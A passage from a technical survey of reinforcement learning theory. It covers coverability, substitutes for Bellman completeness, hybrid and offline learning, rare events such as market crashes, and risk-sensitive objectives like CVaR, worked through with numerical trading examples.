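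### Rich observations and exogenous noise

Two changes that make the state space much larger do not change coverability. The first replaces each state with a huge variety of observations, as in the earlier maze with a camera. If each image can come from only one position, the image's probability given that position is the same for every policy. Ideal data for the maze can then be turned into ideal data for the images by drawing an image for each position with the same probabilities, because these probabilities cancel from the density ratio.

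The other change is to add exogenous noise. Suppose a trader holds between 0 and 10 units and can buy one, sell one or do nothing each day. If we ignore the market, there are 11 positions and three actions, so C_cov is at most 33. Now suppose the state also includes the market's condition, which the trader is too small to affect.

The policy may react to the market, so positions and market conditions can become correlated. For example, a trader who sells in turbulent markets will hold nothing more often during turbulence than at other times. But watching the market does not raise the highest probability with which a policy can reach a given position. The probability of a position together with a market condition is therefore at most the position's reachability times the condition's probability. If positions and conditions are independent in the ideal data, the condition's probability cancels,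 and C_cov is still at most 33, however many conditions the market has.

Earlier measures of how hard an environment is to explore can become arbitrarily large in this situation, which is one of the main reasons theorists are interested in coverability. Some difficulty remains, because profits depend on the market and F still has to distinguish the conditions that call for different actions. The bound also requires F to be complete, and Xie, Foster and colleagues know of no general way to construct a complete class for such environments, even when rewards do not depend on the noise. They describe the bound as a "luckiness" guarantee that applies when F happens to be complete.

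### Weaker coverage conditions that fail

Offline learners can manage with data that cover one good policy. The analogous condition for an exploring learner would be that some data distribution covers the best policy well, but this cannot separate easy problems from hard ones because it holds in every environment, including the tree. A data distribution that matches the best policy's own visits always exists, and its coefficient is exactly 1.

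Coverage of squared Bellman errors is one of the weaker conditions for fixed datasets, and it takes all policies and the function class into account. Xie, Foster and colleagues prove that the existence of data with this property is not enough either. Their environment is a binary tree in which one final action gives a reward of 1 and all other actions give 0. The function class F is complete, and at each step a function in F assigns 1 to a single state-action pair and 0 to all others.

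Suppose the data contain only the winning path. Every wrong function has a Bellman error of 1 somewhere on that path, and no function has a total squared error above H under any policy. The coefficient is therefore at most H, or 20 for a tree with 20 steps. An offline learner could identify the winning path directly from this data, but an exploring learner has to try final actions one at a time and needs about 940,000 episodes to find the right one with probability 0.9.

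Xie, Foster and colleagues prove that, in general, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the horizon or the coefficient, whichever is smaller, as long as there are enough states. Their construction relies on adding up the errors over all steps before comparing them. They leave open whether coverage of Bellman errors at each step separately would be enough.

### Doing without completeness

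Steier notes that one can rarely check in advance whether a class is Bellman-complete. So it matters whether a learner needs only low coverability and a class that contains the optimal value function Q*. Xie, Foster and colleagues left this question open, and later work has found two substitutes for completeness.

In *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024) give the learner a second class, W, of density ratios between the occupancies of different policies. Their algorithm, GLOW, reweights past records with these ratios so that the records resemble another policy's visits. It then keeps the functions whose average Bellman error is close to zero under every weighting in W. The true value function always passes this test because its Bellman errors are zero everywhere. The test does not square the errors, so the noise in the next state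 averages out and GLOW does not need completeness.

Early in learning, a policy may visit state-action pairs that are missing from the data collected so far, which makes the ratio infinite. GLOW therefore caps the weights at a level proportional to the number of rounds so far. The cap can badly distort the test in a round when the policy reaches new pairs, but low coverability limits how many such rounds can occur.

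If W also contains ratios to mixtures of policies, GLOW needs about

H² · C_cov · log(|F||W|/δ) / ε²

episodes. With ten steps, C_cov = 2, a million functions in each class, ε = δ = 0.05 and a constant of 1, that makes 2.45 million. If W contains only the ratios between single policies, the bound becomes H⁴ · C_cov² · log(|F||W|/δ) / ε⁴, which is 196 billion for the same figures. Amortila and colleagues ask whether this gap is necessary.

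Resets are the other substitute. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) assumes that the learner can restart from any state it has already seen, as many simulators allow. Its algorithm, SimGolf, tries the same action in the same state many times and averages the results. In the earlier example with next states worth 0 or 10, averaging 100 draws reduces the mean squared error of the target from 20.25 to about 0.2. The learner can then measure Bellman errors directly, so realizability of Q* is enough.

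SimGolf needs about H⁵ · C_cov² · log(|F|/δ) / ε⁴ episodes, where returns can be as large as H. With ten steps, C_cov = 2, a million functions, δ = 0.05 and an error of 5% of the largest return, this comes to 108 million episodes if the constant is 1. The result also covers environments with exogenous noise for which no complete class is known, provided that the rewards do not depend on the noise. The final policy runs without resets, but training requires them, so SimGolf cannot be trained in a live market, where a crash cannot be replayed to try another action.

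Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that realizability of Q* and low coverability are not enough without resets. They argue by analogy with fixed datasets, for which Foster and colleagues proved that concentrability and realizability are insufficient. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) reviews several exponential lower bounds for linear classes that contain Q*, some of which hold even if the best action is always better than the others by a minimum gap. These bounds do not settle the conjecture, which concerns environments with low coverability.

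No proof or counterexample has appeared since, and recent papers still assume completeness. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) uses completeness to show that low coverability also implies a low value of a newer measure of difficulty. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), which studies learners that must protect the privacy of the people in their data, assumes coverability and completeness.

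### Learning a policy without a value function

Some methods search a class of policies Π directly, without a value function class. Agnostic policy learning asks only for a policy nearly as good as the best in Π, even if no policy in Π is optimal. Low coverability is not enough for such learners. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) describes low-rank environments in which C_cov is bounded by a constant but the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with H. The paper leaves open whether a simulator would help.

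In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) proved that it does not, even if the learner can query any action in any state, including states it has never visited. Their environment is a combination lock with one correct action at each step, and only the full correct sequence earns the reward. The hidden state is good until the first mistake and bad afterward. The learner sees an image instead of the hidden state.

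With only two hidden states per step, C_cov is 2, counting states instead of state-action pairs. The learner almost never sees the same image twice, so it can rarely recognise a state and try another action there, which would make an ordinary combination lock easy. The simulator does not help because each step after the first has 2^H images of the good state and 2^(2H) images of the bad one. For 20 steps, an image picked at random shows the good state with a probability of about one in a million.

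The theorem shows that algorithms that make no random choices and return a policy from Π need a number of queries that grows exponentially with H to get within 1/8 of the best return. Π satisfies policy completeness, which means that for any policy in Π and any step, Π also contains a policy that takes the best action at that step in every state, if the original policy is followed afterwards. The theorem does not conflict with GOLF or SimGolf, because a value function class for all these locks would be so large that even its logarithm grows exponentially with H.

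A learner can avoid the problem if it can start episodes from a distribution that covers all policies in Π and if Π satisfies policy completeness. Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, a classical algorithm, then needs only a polynomial number of samples. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that such a starting distribution is not enough without policy completeness. They add decoy states that no policy can reach from the real start and in which the final reward is reversed. Episodes now begin in a good state with probability 1/4, a decoy with probability 1/4, and a bad state with probability 1/2. A bad state gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the sequence. The correct sequence therefore gets an average reward of 1/4 + 0 + 1/4 = 1/2, the same as every wrong sequence.

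Data on unreachable states causes the difficulty here, as in the example with planted states. If the learner can also return to images it has already seen, it can try both final actions from the same image, find out which kind of state the image shows, and work backwards from there. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that the two kinds of reset together make agnostic learning possible with a polynomial number of samples in environments with a few hidden states, if the starting distribution satisfies the stronger pushforward condition.

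### Combining a log with fresh data

Hybrid reinforcement learning covers the common case in which a learner has a log and can also collect new data. Amortila and colleagues give a general method, H2O, that turns an offline algorithm into a hybrid one. In each round, H2O runs the offline algorithm on a mixture of logged and newly collected records, follows the resulting policy for one episode, and adds the records from that episode to the mixture.

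H2O mainly requires that the offline algorithm's error bound depend only on how well the data cover the best policy and the policy the algorithm returns, with very large density ratios capped. The algorithm does not have to be pessimistic, because if it overestimates a policy that the log covers poorly, H2O plays that policy and obtains the missing data. It does not have to be optimistic either, because the log already covers a good policy.

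Applied to a variant of an existing offline method, the recipe gives an algorithm called HyGLOW, which needs about

H² · (C_cov + C*) · log(|F||W|/δ) / ε²

episodes, where C* is the concentrability coefficient of the log for the best policy. With C* = 2 and the figures used for GLOW, that is 4.9 million, twice as many as for GLOW itself. In this bound the log does not save any episodes. What it saves is computation. GOLF and GLOW have to find the most optimistic function among all those that fit the data, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently for general classes. HyGLOW replaces that search with a problem that standard methods can solve when both classes are linear and one relaxes the cap on the weights suitably.

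### Choosing what to cover

In the work described so far, coverability mostly appears in the analysis, and the algorithms do not try to achieve good coverage. In *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (2024), Philip Amortila, Dylan Foster and Akshay Krishnamurthy made coverage itself the goal. They score a mixture of policies with occupancy d^p by the largest value, over all policies π, of

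E_{d^π}[ d^π / (d^p + ε · d^π) ]

and look for the mixture with the lowest score. The term with ε limits the ratio to 1/ε where the mixture has no data. Because the average runs over π's own visits, a pair that no policy reaches often has little effect on the score. In a known environment, the search reduces to a series of ordinary policy optimisation problems, which practitioners can solve approximately with existing software. The resulting data can then serve for any reward function.

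A learner that needs data on particular pairs can instead set a target number of visits for each one. Aymen Al-Marjani, Andrea Tirinzoni and Emilie Kaufmann called this problem active coverage in 2023. They proved a lower bound on the number of episodes needed, which depends on how quickly the best mixture of policies can collect those visits in the given environment. They also gave an algorithm that nearly matches the bound.

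Suppose the trader wants five records of each of the four pairs of day and action. Ten calm days are enough for the calm pairs. The crash pairs need ten crashes, which take 25,000 trading days on average, or 100 years. A better exploration strategy cannot shorten the wait, because the trader's actions don't affect when crashes occur.

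## What an average guarantee leaves open in rare states

If crashes happen once in ten years, a trader has to wait about a century to record ten of them. None of the guarantees for offline or exploring learners requires that wait, because they ensure an expected return close to the best one, and such a rare state has little weight in an expected return. How much that low weight matters depends on why the state is rare.

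### One log and three possible futures

A log like the coin-tossing predecessor's, with crashes on 0.0004 of the days, can come before very different futures:

| Situation | Crash share in the log | Crash share under the new policy | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trader is too small to move the market | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 2 |
| The trader's own selling sets off crashes | 0.0004 | 0.2 | 1,000 |
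| The market changes after the log ends | 0.0004 | Unknown | 2, if calculated from the log |

For the small trader, the coverage condition holds and the guarantee applies in full, although the log contains very few crash records.

The density ratio can become large when the trader can cause crashes. Suppose each day now has two decisions. In the morning, the trader sells lightly or heavily. Heavy selling causes a crash with probability 0.2, and light selling never does. The predecessor sold heavily one day in 500, which gives 0.2/500 = 0.0004 crashes per day. In the afternoon, the predecessor tossed the usual coin, so only 0.0002 of the logged days include cutting in a crash. A new policy that sells heavily every morning and cuts in every crash will cut in a crash one day in five, so the density ratio is 0.2/0.0002 = 1,000.

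With 2,500 logged days, returns between 0 and 1, a log factor of 5 and a constant of 1, the central guarantee bounds the error for this policy at 2 × √(1,000 × 5 / 2,500) = 2.8. That exceeds the range of returns, so it guarantees nothing. This is appropriate, because the log contains about one crash. The problem is also easy to detect in advance, because the log has only about five mornings of heavy selling. A policy that always sells lightly still has a coefficient of 2 and an error bound of 0.13.

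No such warning appears if the market changes. All the theorems assume that the transition and reward probabilities stay the same as when the log was recorded. If crashes become ten times as frequent and nothing else changes, the true ratio for cutting in a crash rises from 2 to 20. In a problem with a single decision, the guarantee would still hold with C = 20, but nobody could calculate that number from the log. If buyers disappear and cutting no longer avoids the loss, even a small C doesn't help, because a longer log from the old market would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong reward. The same can happen if many other traders adopt a similar policy, because the log only records how the market reacted to one seller.

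### Ten years of trading days

The small trader's log meets every condition. The chance of seeing no crash in 2,500 days is still 0.9996^2,500, or about 37%, and the chance that the log includes both holding and cutting in a crash is about 15%. C is 2 whichever records the log contains, because C depends only on the distribution that generated them.

If daily rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error bound is √(2 × 5 / 2,500), or about 0.06. The log factor of 5 corresponds to about eight candidate functions and δ = 0.05. A policy that acts perfectly on calm days and wrongly in every crash loses at most 0.0004 per day on average, about 1/160 of the bound. The bound shrinks to 0.0004 only after 62.5 million days of data, or 250,000 years.

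An average guarantee still allows errors in rare states when the learner explores. A learner that acts wrongly in every crash has a regret of at most 0.0004 · T after T days. The regret bound that Xie and colleagues proved for GOLF is larger than this for the first 50,000 years, even if we drop its logarithms and set its constant to 1, which leaves √(2T).

None of this is a defect if a crash is no worse than an ordinary bad day, since the trader then has little reason to care. Suppose instead that a crash can cost 1,000 times the daily scale. A policy that takes this loss whenever it could have avoided it now loses 0.4 per day, so an accuracy of 0.1 would be enough to rule it out. But V_max is now 1,000, and the required number of days grows with its square:

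1,000² × 2 × 5 / 0.1² = 10^9

That is 4 million years of trading. Much of this comes from a crude proof, which treats returns as if they could be anywhere in the range on any day. Wang, Oertell and colleagues (2024), in *More Benefits of Being Distributional*, obtain a better bound with a learner that estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. It keeps every candidate distribution that makes the recorded outcomes nearly as probable as the best-fitting one does, and then applies pessimism to what remains. For a single decision, their bound is of the order of

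√(Var · C · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n) + V_max · C · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n

where Var is the variance of the comparison policy's return. For a policy that loses 1,000 in every crash, the variance is about 0.0004 × 1,000² = 400. With the same log factor of 5, the first term reaches 0.1 after 400,000 days, or 1,600 years, in which there would be about 160 crashes. The second term adds 0.025 at that point, so the whole bound reaches 0.1 only after about 583,000 days.

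If cutting limits the loss to 100, the variance for the sensible policy falls to about 4. The second term then dominates, and the bound requires about 122,000 days, which contain 49 crashes. The variance-based bound therefore comes much closer to being a requirement on the number of crashes, as one would expect of a sound answer.

This improvement requires the learner's class to contain distributions and not just averages, which usually makes the class larger. Wang and colleagues also assume a version of Bellman completeness for whole distributions. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) obtains the same bound, under the same kind of assumption, by using likelihood as the loss function.

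### Accuracy inside the rare state

One can also ask how accurate the learned values are on crash days alone. Let G be a set of states that the policy visits with probability p, and let g be the squared Bellman error. The average of g over the policy's visits to G is

E_{d^π}[g | G] = E_{d^π}[g · 1_G] / p ≤ (C/p) · E_μ[g]

where 1_G equals 1 in G and 0 elsewhere. The inequality uses the change of measure from the offline proofs and then extends the average from G to all states, which can only make it larger. Since E_μ[g] is of the order of V_max² · log(|F|/δ)/n, the squared error inside G is of the order of

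V_max² · log(|F|/δ) / (np/C)

This is the ordinary bound with np/C in place of n. For the trading-day log, np/C is 2,500 × 0.0004 / 2 = 0.5, which is also the expected number of crash records that show the policy's own action. With rewards between 0 and 1, reaching a root-mean-square error of 0.05 takes 4,000 trading days of data if the error is averaged over all days, but 10 million trading days, or 40,000 years, if it is averaged over crash days alone.

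The factor C/p cannot be smaller in general. Suppose a candidate function is exact everywhere except for cutting in a crash, where it is off by 1. Its mean squared error under the data distribution is 0.0002. Multiplying by C/p = 5,000 gives 1, which equals its squared error for cutting in a crash.

When decisions affect later states, a learner also has to know what happens after a crash. Jiang and Xie point out that estimating a policy's values accurately from particular starting points requires data that cover everything the policy does from there on. Suppose, as in an earlier variant, that one crash in five leads straight to another, and that γ = 0.9. Crashes then make up about 12% of the discounted occupancy of an episode that starts in a crash, but only 0.04% of the data. The coin-tossing log has a coefficient of 2 for episodes that start on a typical day and about 610 for episodes that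 start in a crash.

### Pessimism without any crash records

A cautious algorithm may still have no basis for choosing between actions in a state missing from the data. In the pessimistic method of Rashidinejad and colleagues for problems with one decision, an action with no records in a state gets an estimated reward of 0 and a penalty of 1. If the log has no crashes, holding and cutting both score −1 in a crash. The algorithm may return either, so the trader's behaviour in a crash could depend on which action the program lists first.

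The result can be worse if the log contains crashes and the predecessor held in all of them. With enough records, the lower bound for holding approaches its true reward. That reward is low but still above the worst case that the algorithm assumes for cutting, which the predecessor never tried in a crash, so the learner holds.

Pessimism protects against being misled by lucky outcomes in the data, as in the earlier bandit example, but it cannot supply missing records, such as those of crashes. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* uses the term "intrinsic uncertainty" for missing information about the best policy's path, and proves that no algorithm can eliminate the resulting loss.

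The guarantee nevertheless survives, for a reason that a short calculation makes clear. Take a state with probability p in which the predecessor chose the best action half the time. The chance that n records never show that action in that state is (1 − p/2)^n, and the missing information costs at most 1 each time the state comes up. The expected loss is therefore at most

p · (1 − p/2)^n

For large n, this loss is greatest when p is about 2/n, where it equals about 0.74/n. With 2,500 days, no single state can contribute more than 0.0003 per day, whatever its probability. A rarer state is more likely to be missing from the log, but it also comes up less often afterwards. The total loss from S such states is of order S/n, which is the second term in the bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues.

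### States that some algorithms set aside

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) explicitly sets aside states that are hard to reach. It studies an agent that first explores without seeing any rewards, then has to find a near-optimal policy for any reward function it is given. Such an agent cannot gather much data on states that are hard to reach under every policy, so the paper calls a state significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with at least a chosen threshold probability.

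For each state and step, the algorithm sets an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that state at that step and learns policies that collect it. It then gathers data with an equal mixture of all these policies. The density ratio at any significant state is then at most 2 · S · |A| · H, but there is no such limit for the other states.

The algorithm can afford this because of how Jin and colleagues set the threshold, at ε/(2SH²). There are at most S · H combinations of state and step below it. If each reward is between 0 and 1, going wrong in one of them costs at most H. The total loss is then at most

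S · H × ε/(2SH²) × H = ε/2

which is half of the permitted error. In the trading-day example with ε = 0.05, the threshold is 0.0125, so the algorithm may set aside anything rarer than once in 80 days. A crash is far below that. If a crash can cost 1,000 and the target accuracy is 0.1, dividing both by 1,000 to bring rewards back into the standard range gives a threshold of 0.000025, and a crash now counts as significant. The definition does respond to severity, but only if someone says beforehand how bad a crash can be.

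Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, run a single learning process instead of a separate search for each state. The process uses an artificial reward that shrinks as the agent visits a state-action pair more often. In their version, a combination of state, action and step is significant if the resulting exploration policy visits it often enough. They prove that every policy visits the remaining combinations with total probability at most order ε/H, and they assume the worst case there instead of estimating what happens.

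A guarantee that has to hold in every state requires more episodes. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) considers games in which two players act at the same time. Its algorithm looks for an approximate equilibrium in which neither player can gain much by deviating, whichever state they start from, including states that play seldom reaches. The number of episodes it needs is proportional to 1/p_reach, where p_reach is the smallest probability of reaching any relevant state-action pair. For a pair as rare as a crash, this factor is 2,500. It has the same role as 1/p in the bound for accuracy inside a rare state.

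### What a record without failures can prove

A log with no crashes is still evidence about how common crashes are, but the evidence is weak. If the probability of a crash is p and the days are independent, the chance of n days without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If crashes were more frequent than this, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. So 3/n is an upper limit on p with 95% confidence.

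After 2,500 trading days (ten years) without a crash, the upper limit on the daily crash probability is 0.0012, or one crash every 3.3 years. Showing that crashes happen less than once in ten years takes about 7,500 days without one, or 30 years. If a crash costs 1,000 times the daily scale, the ten-year record is consistent with an expected loss of up to 1.2 per day, which is more than the trader's maximum gain on a calm day.

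The same limit applies to testing a policy before deployment. At 95% confidence, a thousand test episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. Only the crashes in the test show how the policy behaves in a crash, and ten crashes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% in crashes. A better learning algorithm cannot improve on these limits, because they depend on what the test data can rule out. The limits are weaker when similar days cluster together, since a long calm spell contains less information than the same number of independent days.

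### Knowing the way back

So far a rare state has mattered in proportion to how often it comes up, but this no longer holds if the agent can get stuck there. In *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) judge a policy by its average reward per step over an unlimited future. The natural coverage condition would use the policy's stationary distribution, which is the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. This condition would require no data on transient states, which are those with a share of zero.

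Their example of the problem has two states. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step in state 1 and nothing in state 2. In each state it can stay, which always works, or try to leave. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt to leave succeeds one time in a million from state 1 and one time in ten from state 2. The best policy stays in state 1 and tries to leave state 2, so it spends all of its long-run time in state 1.

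Suppose the log has a million records of each action in state 1 and ten of each in state 2. There is about a 13% chance that none of these records shows a successful departure, in which case the two actions look the same in both states. A learner that has to guess may then choose to leave state 1 and stay in state 2. Its policy will eventually reach state 2 and stay there, so its long-run average is 0 instead of 1.

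The wrong choice in state 1 does little harm by itself, because a policy that tries to leave both states spends only about one step in 100,000 in state 2. The damage comes from failing to return from state 2 to state 1. Discounting makes the difference in return very small. With γ = 0.9 and a start in state 1, even the policy that gets stuck has a return only 0.00009 below the best possible return of 10.

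Zurek and colleagues prove that this obstacle is general. No amount of data on the target policy's stationary distribution is enough for a guarantee that depends only on properties of that policy. They also prove that a limited amount of data on the transient states solves the problem. The number of records needed of the policy's action in each transient state is of the order of the square of the policy's hitting radius, up to logarithmic factors. The hitting radius is the average time the policy takes to reach a suitably chosen central state from the worst starting state. The number of records needed hardly grows as the target accuracy becomes stricter.

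### Can calm days teach a learner about crashes?

The calculations above mostly treat a crash as a separate state that only crash records give information about. A defender of average guarantees can reply that practical learners fit one function to all states, and that a good function class lets them apply what they learn on calm days to crashes.

A learner can sometimes estimate the outcome in a rare state that its data don't contain. Suppose a trader sees the day's market move x, in percent, before choosing whether to hold or cut a position. Holding earns θ · x plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and cutting earns nothing. On calm days x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and in a crash it is −20. The true θ is 1, so holding in a crash loses 20 on average. If the log has 2,500 calm days and no crashes, and the trader held on half of those days, the learner can estimate θ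 with a standard error of 0.028. Its estimate of the crash loss then has a standard error of about 0.6, or 3% of the loss.

Feature coverage can also hold with a small coefficient when the data leave out a rare state. If the data distribution contains no crashes, the density ratio for holding in a crash is infinite. But the average squared feature is 0.5 in the data and 1.16 for a policy that always holds, so the feature covariance coefficient is only 2.3.

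These results assume that the loss grows linearly as the move goes from −1 to −20. Suppose a move of x also brings an extra cost of 0.03 · x², for example because buyers become scarce when moves are large. On calm days this extra cost is 0.03, about one standard error, which is too small to detect reliably in 2,500 days of data. In a crash it is 12, which raises the loss from 20 to 32. A cautious modeller might therefore add a separate feature for holding in a crash. In data without crashes that feature is always zero, so the coverage coefficient becomes infinite. If crashes occur in the data at their usual rate, the coverage coefficient for a crash day is at least 5,000, the same as with separate estimates for each state-action pair.

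Bellman completeness can make such a feature necessary. In a two-day version of the original linear example, a trader who cuts on the first day has to stay out on the second, while one who holds can choose again. After a calm day the next move is +1 or −1, and after a crash it is +10 or −10. The option to choose again is worth 0.5 after a calm day and 5 after a crash, because the trader will hold only if the move is positive. The correct value of holding on the first day is therefore x + 0.5 on calm days and x + 5 in a crash. No straight line can represent both, and the best line for calm days gives holding in a crash a value of −19.5 instead of −15.

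The original class could extrapolate from calm days to crashes, but it was not complete. Adding a separate constant for crashes makes it complete but prevents this extrapolation, because only records of what follows a crash can determine the constant. The conflict would disappear if the days after a crash were like any others. The reply therefore works when crashes follow the same rules as calm days, but a log of calm days cannot establish that they do.

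Knowledge from outside the log can help. Jiang and Xie describe how to build an approximately complete class from a list of candidate environments, by adding the one-step updates under every candidate and repeating this for about as many rounds as there are steps. With a good list of market models, a log from a calm period may then be enough to identify the right one, because whoever wrote the list has supplied the information about crashes.

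Approximate completeness also does not guarantee that the function class is adequate in a crash. In the usual analyses, the error from an incomplete class is a root-mean-square average over the data distribution. If crashes make up 0.04% of the data, a class that is exact on calm days and off by 1 in every crash has an error of √0.0004 = 0.02, so it counts as approximately complete.

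## Guarantees that target the tail or the worst case

Theorists can change the objective to give rare losses more weight than an expected return does, or to prepare the learner for environments worse than the one that produced its data. Both changes strengthen the guarantee for crashes but require more data.

### Averaging over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst fraction τ of cases. When τ = 1, it equals the expected return, and as τ shrinks, it approaches the worst possible outcome.

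Suppose the trader can no longer see at the opening whether a crash is coming, and so must either hold every day or cut every day. Holding earns 1 on a calm day and loses 1,000 in a crash. Cutting earns nothing on a calm day and loses 100 in a crash. The probability of a crash is still 0.0004.

| Fraction τ | CVaR of holding | CVaR of cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected return) | 0.60 | −0.04 |
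| 0.05 | −7.0 | −0.8 |
| 0.01 | −39.0 | −4 |
| 0.0004 | −1,000 | −100 |

Holding is better by expected return, while cutting is better by CVaR for any τ below 0.36. But the worst 5% of days are still mostly calm, and only 0.8% of them are crashes. The tail consists entirely of crashes only if τ is no larger than the probability of a crash.

For calculations, theorists use an equivalent formula:

CVaR_τ(X) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − X, 0)] / τ }

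Here b is a threshold, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. For holding at τ = 0.01, the best threshold is 1, and the average shortfall is 0.0004 × 1,001 = 0.4004. Dividing by τ gives 40.04, and subtracting that from the threshold gives the −39.04 in the table.

When an episode has several steps, the best action can depend on earlier rewards. A trader who has already earned most of b, for example, has less shortfall left to avoid. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that adding the unearned part of b to the state turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process.

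### The price of a small τ

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, prove how much harder learning becomes as τ shrinks. Their argument compares two actions whose return is either 0 or 1. One fails with probability τ, so the worst fraction τ consists entirely of failures and its CVaR is 0. The other fails slightly less often, with probability τ − η, and has a CVaR of η/τ. Telling them apart takes on the order of τ/η² records. If g is the gap in CVaR, this equals

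1 / (τ · g²)

For τ = 0.0004 and a gap of 0.1, this comes to 250,000 trading days, or 1,000 years. About 100 of those days are failures. The number of failures depends only on the gap, and the factor 1/τ accounts for the time needed to observe that many.

For problems with S states, |A| actions and total rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the regret over T episodes can be at least of order √(S|A|T/τ). Their algorithm has regret of order √(S|A|T)/τ in general, and matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors if every policy's return has a continuous distribution with a minimum density. The trading example violates this condition because its returns take only a few values. At τ = 0.0004, the general rate is 50 times the lower bound, so reaching the same average regret per episode takes 2,500 times as many episodes.

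Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removes the condition without changing the algorithm. The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most its average. The algorithm could always choose b = 0, which scores 0, so the threshold it chooses must score at least 0, which requires the estimated average shortfall to be at most τ. The variance is therefore at most τ plus an estimation error, whereas the earlier proof had to allow for a variance of 1.

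Chen's bound has other terms that still grow as 1/τ, so the improvement appears only once the main term dominates, which requires T to exceed about S²|A|²H⁴/τ². For the trading day, with two states, two actions and τ = 0.0004, that is 100 million days.

Even at the better rate, τ is hard to choose. With a constant of 1 and no logarithms, an average CVaR error of 0.05 takes S|A|/(τ · 0.05²) days, which is 1,600 days for τ = 1, 32,000 for τ = 0.05 and 4 million for τ = 0.0004. At τ = 0.05, a policy that acts wrongly in every crash loses at most 0.0004/0.05 = 0.008, which is less than 0.05, so the guarantee still allows it. To rule that policy out, the trader has to choose τ close to the probability of a crash and wait thousands of years.

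### CVaR from a fixed log

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, extend pessimistic value iteration to a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. They need only single-policy coverage, where the comparison policy is now the best one for the chosen risk measure. For CVaR of the total return, the error after n episodes is of the order of

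(H²/τ) · √(S · C / n)

up to logarithms and a small rounding error. The density ratio has the same definition as before, so C can stay at 2 while the sample requirement grows as 1/τ². For the version of the trading day in which the trader sees the state, an error of 0.05 takes 640,000 days at τ = 0.05 and 10 billion days at τ = 0.0004, with a constant of 1.

The argument with two actions also applies to a fixed log, so at least one factor of 1/τ is unavoidable, but it is unclear whether the second is necessary. Wang, Lyu and colleagues derive a lower bound for their whole family of risk measures, but for CVaR it equals zero whenever τ is below 1 − 1/(2H). The bound relies on a return that is positive with a probability of only 1/(2H), so for these values of τ, the worst τ fraction of returns is zero whatever the learner does.

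Entropic risk, which averages an exponential function of the return, can require even more data. In the same analysis, its error bound contains a factor e^(κH), where κ is the degree of risk aversion and H is the number of steps. For κ = 1 and H = 10, this factor is about 22,000, and the number of episodes needed grows with its square. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) explains that the standard proofs do not carry over because they rely on the expected total being the sum of the expected rewards. For single decisions, *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends pessimism to a broad class of risk measures.

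### Applying CVaR at every step

A policy with a good CVaR for the total return may still enter a disastrous state if other rewards offset the loss. Iterated CVaR is stricter because each Bellman update uses the CVaR of the next state's value instead of its average.

Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, study this objective for a learner with a simulator that can draw a next state for any state-action pair, so coverage is not an obstacle. Their algorithm needs at most about

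S · |A| / ((1−γ)^4 · τ² · ε²)

draws. They also prove a lower bound with 1/τ in place of 1/τ² when τ is small.

If τ is no larger than p_min, the smallest positive transition probability, only the worst possible next state matters. The learner then needs about S · |A| / p_min draws, regardless of ε, because it only has to see each worst outcome once. For an outcome with probability 0.0004, about 7,500 draws give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. So few draws are enough because the objective is crude and ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is. A trader who followed it would cut every day, even if crashes came once in a million years.

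### Planning for the worst nearby environment

Deng and colleagues define CVaR equivalently as the lowest average that an adversary can produce by multiplying each outcome's probability by at most 1/τ while keeping the total probability at 1. An iterated CVaR learner therefore plans for the worst environment in a set around the estimated one.

Distributionally robust learning generalises this idea. The designer chooses a distance between probability distributions and a radius σ. For each state and action, the uncertainty set contains every next-state distribution within σ of the estimate. The learner looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over the environments in the set.

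Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, combine this with pessimism for a fixed log. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probabilities. Their robust coverage coefficient is

C_rob = largest min{d_P^π*(s,a), 1/S} / μ(s,a)

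where π* is the best robust policy, and the maximum runs over all state-action pairs, all steps and all environments P in the set. It is the clipped coefficient of Li and colleagues with one change: the data must cover what the policy would do in every environment considered possible.

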